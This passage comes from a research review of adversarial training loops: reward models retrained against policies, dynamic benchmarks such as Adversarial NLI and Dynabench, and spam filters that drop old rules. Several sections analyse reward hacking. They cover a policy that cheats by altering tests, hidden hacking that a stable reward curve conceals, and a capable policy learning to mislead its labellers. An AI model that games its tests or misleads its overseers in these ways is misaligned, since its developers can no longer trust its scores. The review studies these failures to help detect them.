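In the accompanying theorem, Juneja and colleagues argue that penalizing each player makes the game regular enough for optimistic GDA to converge. That works in zero-sum games with payoffs like xy, but in other games the penalty also has to be strong enough relative to the players' effect on each other. For example, if one player's payoff is 2xy − x²/2 and the other's is 2xy − y²/2, both players are penalized, but gradient steps increase x and y without limit when they start equal and positive. Juneja and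 colleagues do not claim that their training finds an equilibrium.

The reward model worked well as a target for later training. Juneja and colleagues used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on a set of 500 problems was 86.8 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent when training rewarded only correct final answers. On engineering entrance examinations, which were unlike the training problems, the figures were 58.6 and 48.2 per cent.

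### Stable training that misses the true goal

Exploitation of a frozen measure, oscillation and steady improvement produce different patterns. A fourth outcome can be distinguished from improvement only by checking the true goal separately.

| What is happening | Reward | True goal | Old exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits a frozen measure | Keeps rising | Often rises, then falls | Continue to work |
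| Policy and measure oscillate | Swings | Usually swings | Return |
| Both improve | Settles | Rises | Stop working |
| Both settle on a shared blind spot | Settles | Stalls or falls | Stop working |

The last row is the hidden reward hacking that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns about. A stable reward curve would not reveal it. Further retraining would not necessarily help either, because the measure would register no difference that it could be trained to penalize.

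The discriminator in VARL's story task could have such a blind spot. It read only descriptions, so it could not penalize flaws that the descriptions left out, and those flaws could spread. Damani and colleagues accepted this risk to stop the swings in length.

The example answers can also include cheating. In the arithmetic puzzle, they came from another AI model, and 10 per cent of them cheated. As in a GAN, a perfect discriminator would give each kind of answer a score equal to its share of the examples divided by the sum of that share and its share of the policy's passing answers.

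Suppose the perfect discriminator could see only whether an answer altered the tests. At the end of training, cheats made up about 1.6 per cent of the policy's passing answers, so the discriminator would score a cheat at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.016), or about 0.86, and an honest answer at about 0.48. Because cheats would score higher, the policy would cheat more until they made up at least 10 per cent of its passing answers. The policy and the discriminator could then settle there, with the policy reproducing the cheating in its examples.

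The actual policy did better than this calculation predicts. Its cheats may have looked different from those in the examples, or it may have produced too few to learn that they were rewarded. Either way, the 1 per cent rate is not the equilibrium of the idealized game, and it might not last in a longer run.

For UserLM-2.0, the specialized detector is the separate check. If the simulator had fully matched real users, even a new discriminator could only guess, and the average probability would be about 50 per cent instead of 9.4. The last discriminator used in training may have missed differences that a new one could find, or the simulator may have given up some naturalness to cover more of its task, since its reward included both.

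### What a simulated true goal can show

Researchers can run the separate check cheaply when they simulate the true goal. Wolf and colleagues could use their gold model to score any answer at any stage, which would be far too expensive with human raters. This let them see the gold score fall while the reward model's score rose, and measure how much each remedy helped. Such an experiment can show whether a retrained measure comes to agree with the source of its labels, but not whether that source is right.

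Suppose the gold score equals human judgement plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error accounts for a fifth of the score's variance. Among ordinary answers, each extra point of gold score corresponds to an average gain of only 0.8 points in human judgement. A reward model that matched the gold model perfectly would have the same errors, and a policy could exploit them to raise both scores, which would count as complete success in the experiment.

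The gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas human raters disagree and can change their minds. Because its scoring rule is fixed, a single best measure exists, and a reward model trained on pooled data can approach it. If raters' standards shift, old comparisons could become misleading, and pooling them with new ones might make the reward model less accurate.

The relative size of the models also matters. The gold model had 17 times as many parameters as the policy and 100 times as many as the smaller reward models. A policy more capable than the people who label its outputs might learn to mislead them, and their new comparisons would then reinforce the mistake. The four-round experiment could not test this, because its gold labels are correct by definition.

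The puzzle in VARL's experiment has a more solid true goal, since the original tests show whether an answer is correct. Most tasks that need a reward model have no such tests, and the alternative is to ask people. Wu and colleagues had 12 experienced musicians play with three versions of their accompanist. One version, trained to fit the melody but without a discriminator, had learned to repeat safe chords. "It just keeps giving me the same two chords," one musician said. The musicians gave the version with a discriminator the highest average ratings, and rated it significantly higher than the repetitive one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had.

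Those two versions also differed in their training data and in a bonus for varied play, so the ratings do not isolate the discriminator's effect. Wu and colleagues tested that effect more cleanly in simulation by removing only the discriminator. The chords still fitted the melody but became less varied. The musicians confirmed that the repetition mattered to the people playing.

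## Benchmarks and filters revised in rounds by people

A program can retrain a reward model within hours, but people revising a benchmark or a spam filter may need months for each round. They also sometimes discard old checks, which rarely happened in the experiments described so far. Their records are therefore a natural place to look for old exploits coming back.

### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

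In a dynamic benchmark, people keep adding examples that the current model gets wrong, and developers fit a new model to the enlarged dataset. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, gave this practice its first mathematical theory. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. Developers fit a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. Annotators find all the cases that this classifier gets wrong and draw a new collection of examples from them.
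3. The next dataset mixes the original data and all the collections so far, in equal parts.

At the end, the classifiers vote on each case and the majority decides.

The model assumes that the correct labels never change, unlike the payoffs in a time-varying game. It also assumes that some classifier could get every case right, and that the samples are large enough to make sampling error negligible. Real annotators and developers do worse than those in the model, so if progress can stall in the model, it can stall in practice too. The first classifier already has an error of at most ε on the original data. The aim is to reduce the error far below ε, because the last few per cent may include the cases that matter most.

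If developers could fit their data perfectly, three rounds would be enough for a majority vote of the classifiers to always be right. Each new classifier would correctly classify every case an earlier one got wrong, so no two would be wrong about the same case.

### Why progress can stall after three rounds

When the allowed error ε is above zero, classifiers can share mistakes. The second classifier can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of the first one's mistakes, because those mistakes make up half of its data and its total error can't exceed ε. By the same reasoning, the third classifier can be wrong on at most a fraction 3ε of each of the three parts of its data. If the original data represent all cases fairly, these bounds limit how often two classifiers can be wrong on the same case.

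| Pair of classifiers | Share of cases that both get wrong, at most |
|---|---|
| First and second | ε × 2ε = 2ε² |
| First and third | ε × 3ε = 3ε² |
| Second and third | 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² |

The majority is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1 per cent, three rounds reduce the maximum error from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent.

Further rounds may achieve little. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and ε is 10 per cent. Every classifier gets the same 25 hard cases wrong, plus 475 others that differ from round to round. Each classifier is then wrong on 5 per cent of the original data, and also on 5 per cent of each earlier collection, because it shares only the 25 hard cases with any earlier classifier's 500 mistakes. Its error on the whole mixture is therefore 5 per cent, which is within the limit. The vote corrects all the changing mistakes but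 gets the 25 hard cases wrong every time. The annotators find those cases in every round, but the cases never make up enough of the data to force the developers to fix them.

After 21 rounds, the classifiers in this example have made every possible mistake once and can start again with the first 475. By then, the first collection is only one of 22 parts of the data, so a classifier can get that whole collection wrong and still have a total error of about 9.3 per cent. Shirali and colleagues call the underlying problem a form of catastrophic forgetting.

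They prove that for any number of rounds, and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases where the vote's error is at least ε²/8. This is 88 times smaller than the guarantee of 11ε² after three rounds, so later rounds could still bring a substantial improvement. But no number of rounds can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ε² as the developers' fitting improves.

Stalling differs from cycling. In the checking game, the designer drops a check and the optimizer exploits the gap. Here the designers keep every example, nobody tries to exploit a gap, and the vote's error stops falling. Individual classifiers can repeat old mistakes, as in the example, while the vote stays equally accurate.

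Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 10 per cent of cases have random yes-or-no labels, and a classifier is also wrong on 1 per cent of all cases for other reasons. It will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 5 per cent of all cases, so five sixths of the errors that annotators collect will be noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that noise can make up a substantial share of the data for many rounds if it affects more than a share ε of cases. Developers then spend much of their effort on examples whose labels no classifier can reliably predict.

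### Attacking the vote instead of the latest model

The 25 hard cases remain because the annotators attack one classifier at a time. If they attacked the vote instead, its mistakes would be exactly those 25 cases. In the hierarchical design, the annotators look for the vote's mistakes after three ordinary rounds, and those mistakes go into the data for three more rounds. The annotators then attack the second vote in the same way, and after a third set of rounds, a final vote combines the three votes.

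The first vote is wrong in an order-ε² fraction of cases, and the second is wrong in at most an order-ε fraction of those, so the final error is of order ε³. Shirali and colleagues had hoped for ε⁴ but prove that ε³ is the best this design can guarantee.

Two layers take nine rounds instead of three, and a third would bring the total to 27. The organizers cannot save time by running the sets of rounds in parallel, because separate groups of annotators might find the same weaknesses.

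A version of boosting would reduce the error much faster, at an exponential rate. But it has to reweight every possible case after each round, which is impractical when annotators can supply only samples.

### Stalling in simulations

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Shirali and colleagues simulated the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They first trained a small network on each dataset and kept only the examples it labelled correctly, so that a network of that type could get every remaining example right. They then trained new networks round by round, with a program in place of the annotators.

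In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the vote's average error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, the error after four rounds was only weakly correlated with the error after 25 rounds (0.18). The final error was more strongly correlated with how far the vote also made the early networks' shared mistakes, as with the 25 hard cases. That correlation was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The mechanism in the proof therefore seems to occur in ordinary training, although it explains only part of the differences between runs.

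### Studies with human annotators

The main studies with people date from 2019 to 2021. They used models that are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest, but their designs still show what can be learned from repeated revision.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the *Adversarial NLI* benchmark in three rounds. It tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Paid writers wrote statements until they fooled the model or ran out of attempts, and other people checked the labels. Each round's test set contained only confirmed mistakes by that round's model or group of models.

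On Wikipedia passages, the share of statements that the model was confirmed to have misjudged fell over three rounds from 18.3 to 8.1 to 6.9 per cent. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 7.4. But the researchers also switched from the language model BERT to the stronger RoBERTa after the first round and raised the limit on attempts from five to ten, so the new training data may not explain all of the change.

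For a version of BERT trained on more and more of the data, accuracy on the three tests was:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The model scores zero on the first test by design, because the test consists entirely of that model's mistakes. Guessing would score 33 per cent. A new adversarial test therefore makes the current model look worse than it is.

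Accuracy on the first test did not fall noticeably as later rounds added data, so the old weaknesses did not return. But the first round's examples stayed in the training data. To find out whether the weaknesses would return without them, the researchers would have had to train on the later rounds alone.

The writers did change their methods. Numerical reasoning appeared in 38 per cent of a sample from the first round and 32 per cent of one from the second, and it was rarer still in the third. Tricks with word meanings became more common. Three rounds are too few to tell whether this is the first part of a cycle or a lasting shift.

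Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the method into a public platform, starting with four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The last column can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because they used different models and interfaces. In hate speech detection, the later models had the highest accuracy on every round's data, and the last model also scored 94 per cent on a separate set of diagnostic tests. But each model had again trained on all the earlier rounds, so these results may not show accumulated progress.

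Kiela and colleagues warned of cyclical "progress", in which annotators focus on one weakness and improved models forget what mattered earlier. They recommend testing on all past rounds as well as the latest, and expect that if designers do this, annotators will eventually expose and fix any bias. The 25 hard cases are a counterexample to that expectation. Keeping the old data guards against simple forgetting, but developers whose models cannot fit all of it may never fix some mistakes.

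Most such projects also ran for only a few rounds. By 2022, the platform hosted 24 tasks and 559,229 examples, but *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports only 38 rounds of data collection, an average of fewer than two per task.

### Twenty rounds

The longest of these studies, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), instead used many quick rounds on a small problem. It covered only ten passages, and each round took about a day. Three versions ran in parallel for 20 rounds, each collecting 550 new statements per round. Writers in one version saw no model, those in another tried to fool a fixed model, and those in the third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round.

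Experts independently wrote a test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples gave the best accuracy on this test. By the end, the model trained on examples written to fool an updated model made 26 per cent fewer mistakes than the one trained on ordinary examples. It also did significantly better than the one trained on examples written to fool a fixed model. Its accuracy was 84.4 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent for people. Writers fooled the updated model less and less often, but fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate.

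These gains after the third round don't contradict the theorem, which shows only that progress can stall. The theorem also doesn't account for sample size, and here every round added several hundred examples to a small dataset. Comparing the versions is more informative, because the updated-model version ended with slightly fewer usable examples than the others and still did best, so updating the target helped beyond adding data.

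The advantage was limited, and adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different type of model on the three datasets, accuracy was 83.1 per cent with ordinary examples, 84.6 with the fixed target and 85.8 with the updated one. On two outside tests, training on any of the three datasets gave similar results and no improvement over the starting model. The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because performance was levelling off, which fits stalling better than cycling. But they too trained on everything collected so far, so the study could not show what happens after designers drop old examples.

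### A test for returning exploits

Measures in everyday use can supply that missing condition. The checking game suggests testing whether an exploit becomes more common after the designers drop the check that caught it. If it does, the contest may be cycling. If the designers keep their old checks and each version is harder than the last, difficulty is accumulating instead, at least until they run out of room for more checks.

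### Benchmarks that fill up

Benchmarks mostly look like the second case. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical life cycle. A test attracts developers, scores rise until there is little room for improvement, and someone proposes a harder or broader version. SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, gained a second version, and MultiNLI succeeded SNLI. Making a test more demanding does not by itself reopen an old loophole.

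Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. For 654 benchmarks with longer histories, the researchers sorted 1,079 curves of best scores into three groups:

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves |
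|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 |

The middle group includes benchmarks whose scores levelled off for different reasons. A benchmark is saturated if models have reached the highest score it allows, but scores can also level off because methods stop improving or developers lose interest. Ott and colleagues also estimate that their data source included only about a third of the papers that set new records.

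None of these curves could have shown a cycle, because a curve of best scores to date can only stay level or rise, even if the newest models have regained an old weakness. Developers also tend to stop reporting results on old benchmarks, so a returning weakness would go unnoticed unless someone ran new models on retired tests.

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, is a recent example. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 per cent on the full set. Scores rose quickly after the test's release, and its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since revised the set of questions.

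A single revision cannot show a cycle, since even the checking game takes two revisions to return to its first check. To test whether old weaknesses return, one could run successive models on any questions that the benchmark's makers dropped, after removing questions whose answer keys are wrong.

### Spam techniques that died out and persisted

Spam filters have a longer record. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, scores a message by adding points for each rule the message matches, such as one for misspellings of "Viagra", and flags it as spam if the total is high enough. Each rule corresponds to a spamming technique, so researchers can run the filter on old mail to trace how common each technique was.

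Pu and Webb studied three years of spam in their 2006 paper *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007, and compared the results.

| Pattern | Techniques in Pu and Webb's study | Techniques in the repeat study |
|---|---|---|
| Persisted | 64 | 197 |
| Died out | 236 | 316 |
| Mixed or highly variable | 195 | 111 |

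About half the techniques died out in each study, which suggests that spammers often abandon old methods. But the repeat study also counted a technique as extinct if it had been absent all along, so some of the 316 may never have been common in this collection. The two studies also used different versions of the filter, and Irwin and Friedman had to define the patterns themselves because Pu and Webb had not published their definitions.

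A technique that disappeared and came back would often fall into the last group, along with any other technique that varied a lot. The counts therefore can't distinguish cycling from ordinary fluctuation. They also don't show whether a technique died out because filters caught it or for some other reason.

Publishing a rule doesn't always make it useless either. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) gives an example of a public rule that lasted a long time. The rule looked for a particular format in the markers separating the parts of an email, and it matched 17.5 per cent of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. Unlike the optimizer in the checking game, many spammers apparently didn't respond to the published rule.

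### A filter that dropped its old rules

*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, by Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, came closest to testing whether exploits return. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin on 2.2 million archived spam messages collected between 1998 and early 2010. The filter's developers had removed many rules.

| Release | Rules added | Rules removed | Total |
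|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | – | – | 655 |
| July 2003 | 283 | 347 | 591 |
| June 2004 | 187 | 315 | 463 |
| June 2005 | 159 | 122 | 500 |
| January 2007 | 367 | 231 | 636 |
| June 2009 | 92 | 253 | 475 |

The last release had fewer rules than the first, so spammers had an opportunity to return to old techniques.

Spammers seem to have reacted to new rules. In five of the six releases, the new rules matched less spam after the release than before it. The sixth was too recent to judge. Invalid message identifiers imitating Microsoft Outlook fell from 23 to 1 per cent of spam after a rule targeted them. Spammers kept using other techniques despite detection, and illegal characters in subject lines rose from 1 to 5 per cent of spam.

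The evidence that old techniques returned is weaker. Guerra and colleagues identified which filter release had the most rules matching each spam message. The January 2007 release matched the most rules for more than 65 per cent of spam from 2006, but for less than 30 per cent from 2007. Its share rose again in 2010. They suggest that spammers may have gone back to tactics from 2006 because the 2009 release no longer detected those tactics well.

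Cycling would predict this pattern, but the 2010 data end in February, so the evidence for the rise covers only two months of spam. The earlier fall is also ambiguous, because the developers of the 2009 release had already seen the spam of 2007, and their rules might have matched it better even if spammers had changed nothing. The comparison also covers whole releases, not just the rules that the developers removed.

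A second hint comes from messages that nearly all of the six releases had trouble detecting. These messages were most common before 2002, then almost disappeared, and became slightly more common again in later years. Guerra and colleagues think that an older release probably caught them and that the developers later dropped the rules for them as unnecessary. They did not test an older release, so this is a guess.

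### Why field records seldom settle the question

Spam filters in the field face several problems at once. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, lists changes in content and in the proportions of spam and legitimate mail, uncertainty about how harmful mistakes are, as well as opponents who adapt.

The main problem for benchmarks is that growing capability can hide the return of an old weakness. Suppose a model regains a weakness that lowers its score on a retired test by 5 points, while general improvement raises the score by 30. The score still rises by 25 points.

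Changes in incentives can cause similar confusion. A spam technique may disappear because the product it advertised stopped selling, and return when demand recovers, without the filter causing either change. Developers may likewise stop tuning their models to a benchmark because customers no longer care about it.

The population of players also changes. In early 2010, the newest filter release was best for about 60 per cent of spam, but older releases were better for the rest. Guerra and colleagues explain that there were many spammers, some of whom still used old software or trusted old methods. An old technique can then become more common because its users send more mail, even if no spammer has switched back to it. Guerra and colleagues suggest combining old and new filters to deal with this mixture.

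A designer could learn more by continuing to count matches for a dropped rule, without letting them affect the filter's decision, and comparing the counts with those for similar rules still in force. If matches rise equally for both, a general change in spam is the likelier explanation. If they rise only for the dropped rules, spammers are probably exploiting the rules' removal. Choosing which rules to drop at random would be better still, because developers normally remove rules whose techniques are already dying out.

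The spam archive would allow the simpler comparison for the 253 rules that SpamAssassin's developers removed in a June 2009 release. But the part that Guerra and colleagues studied contains only about eight months of spam after that release, and their results suggest that techniques can take years to disappear or return.
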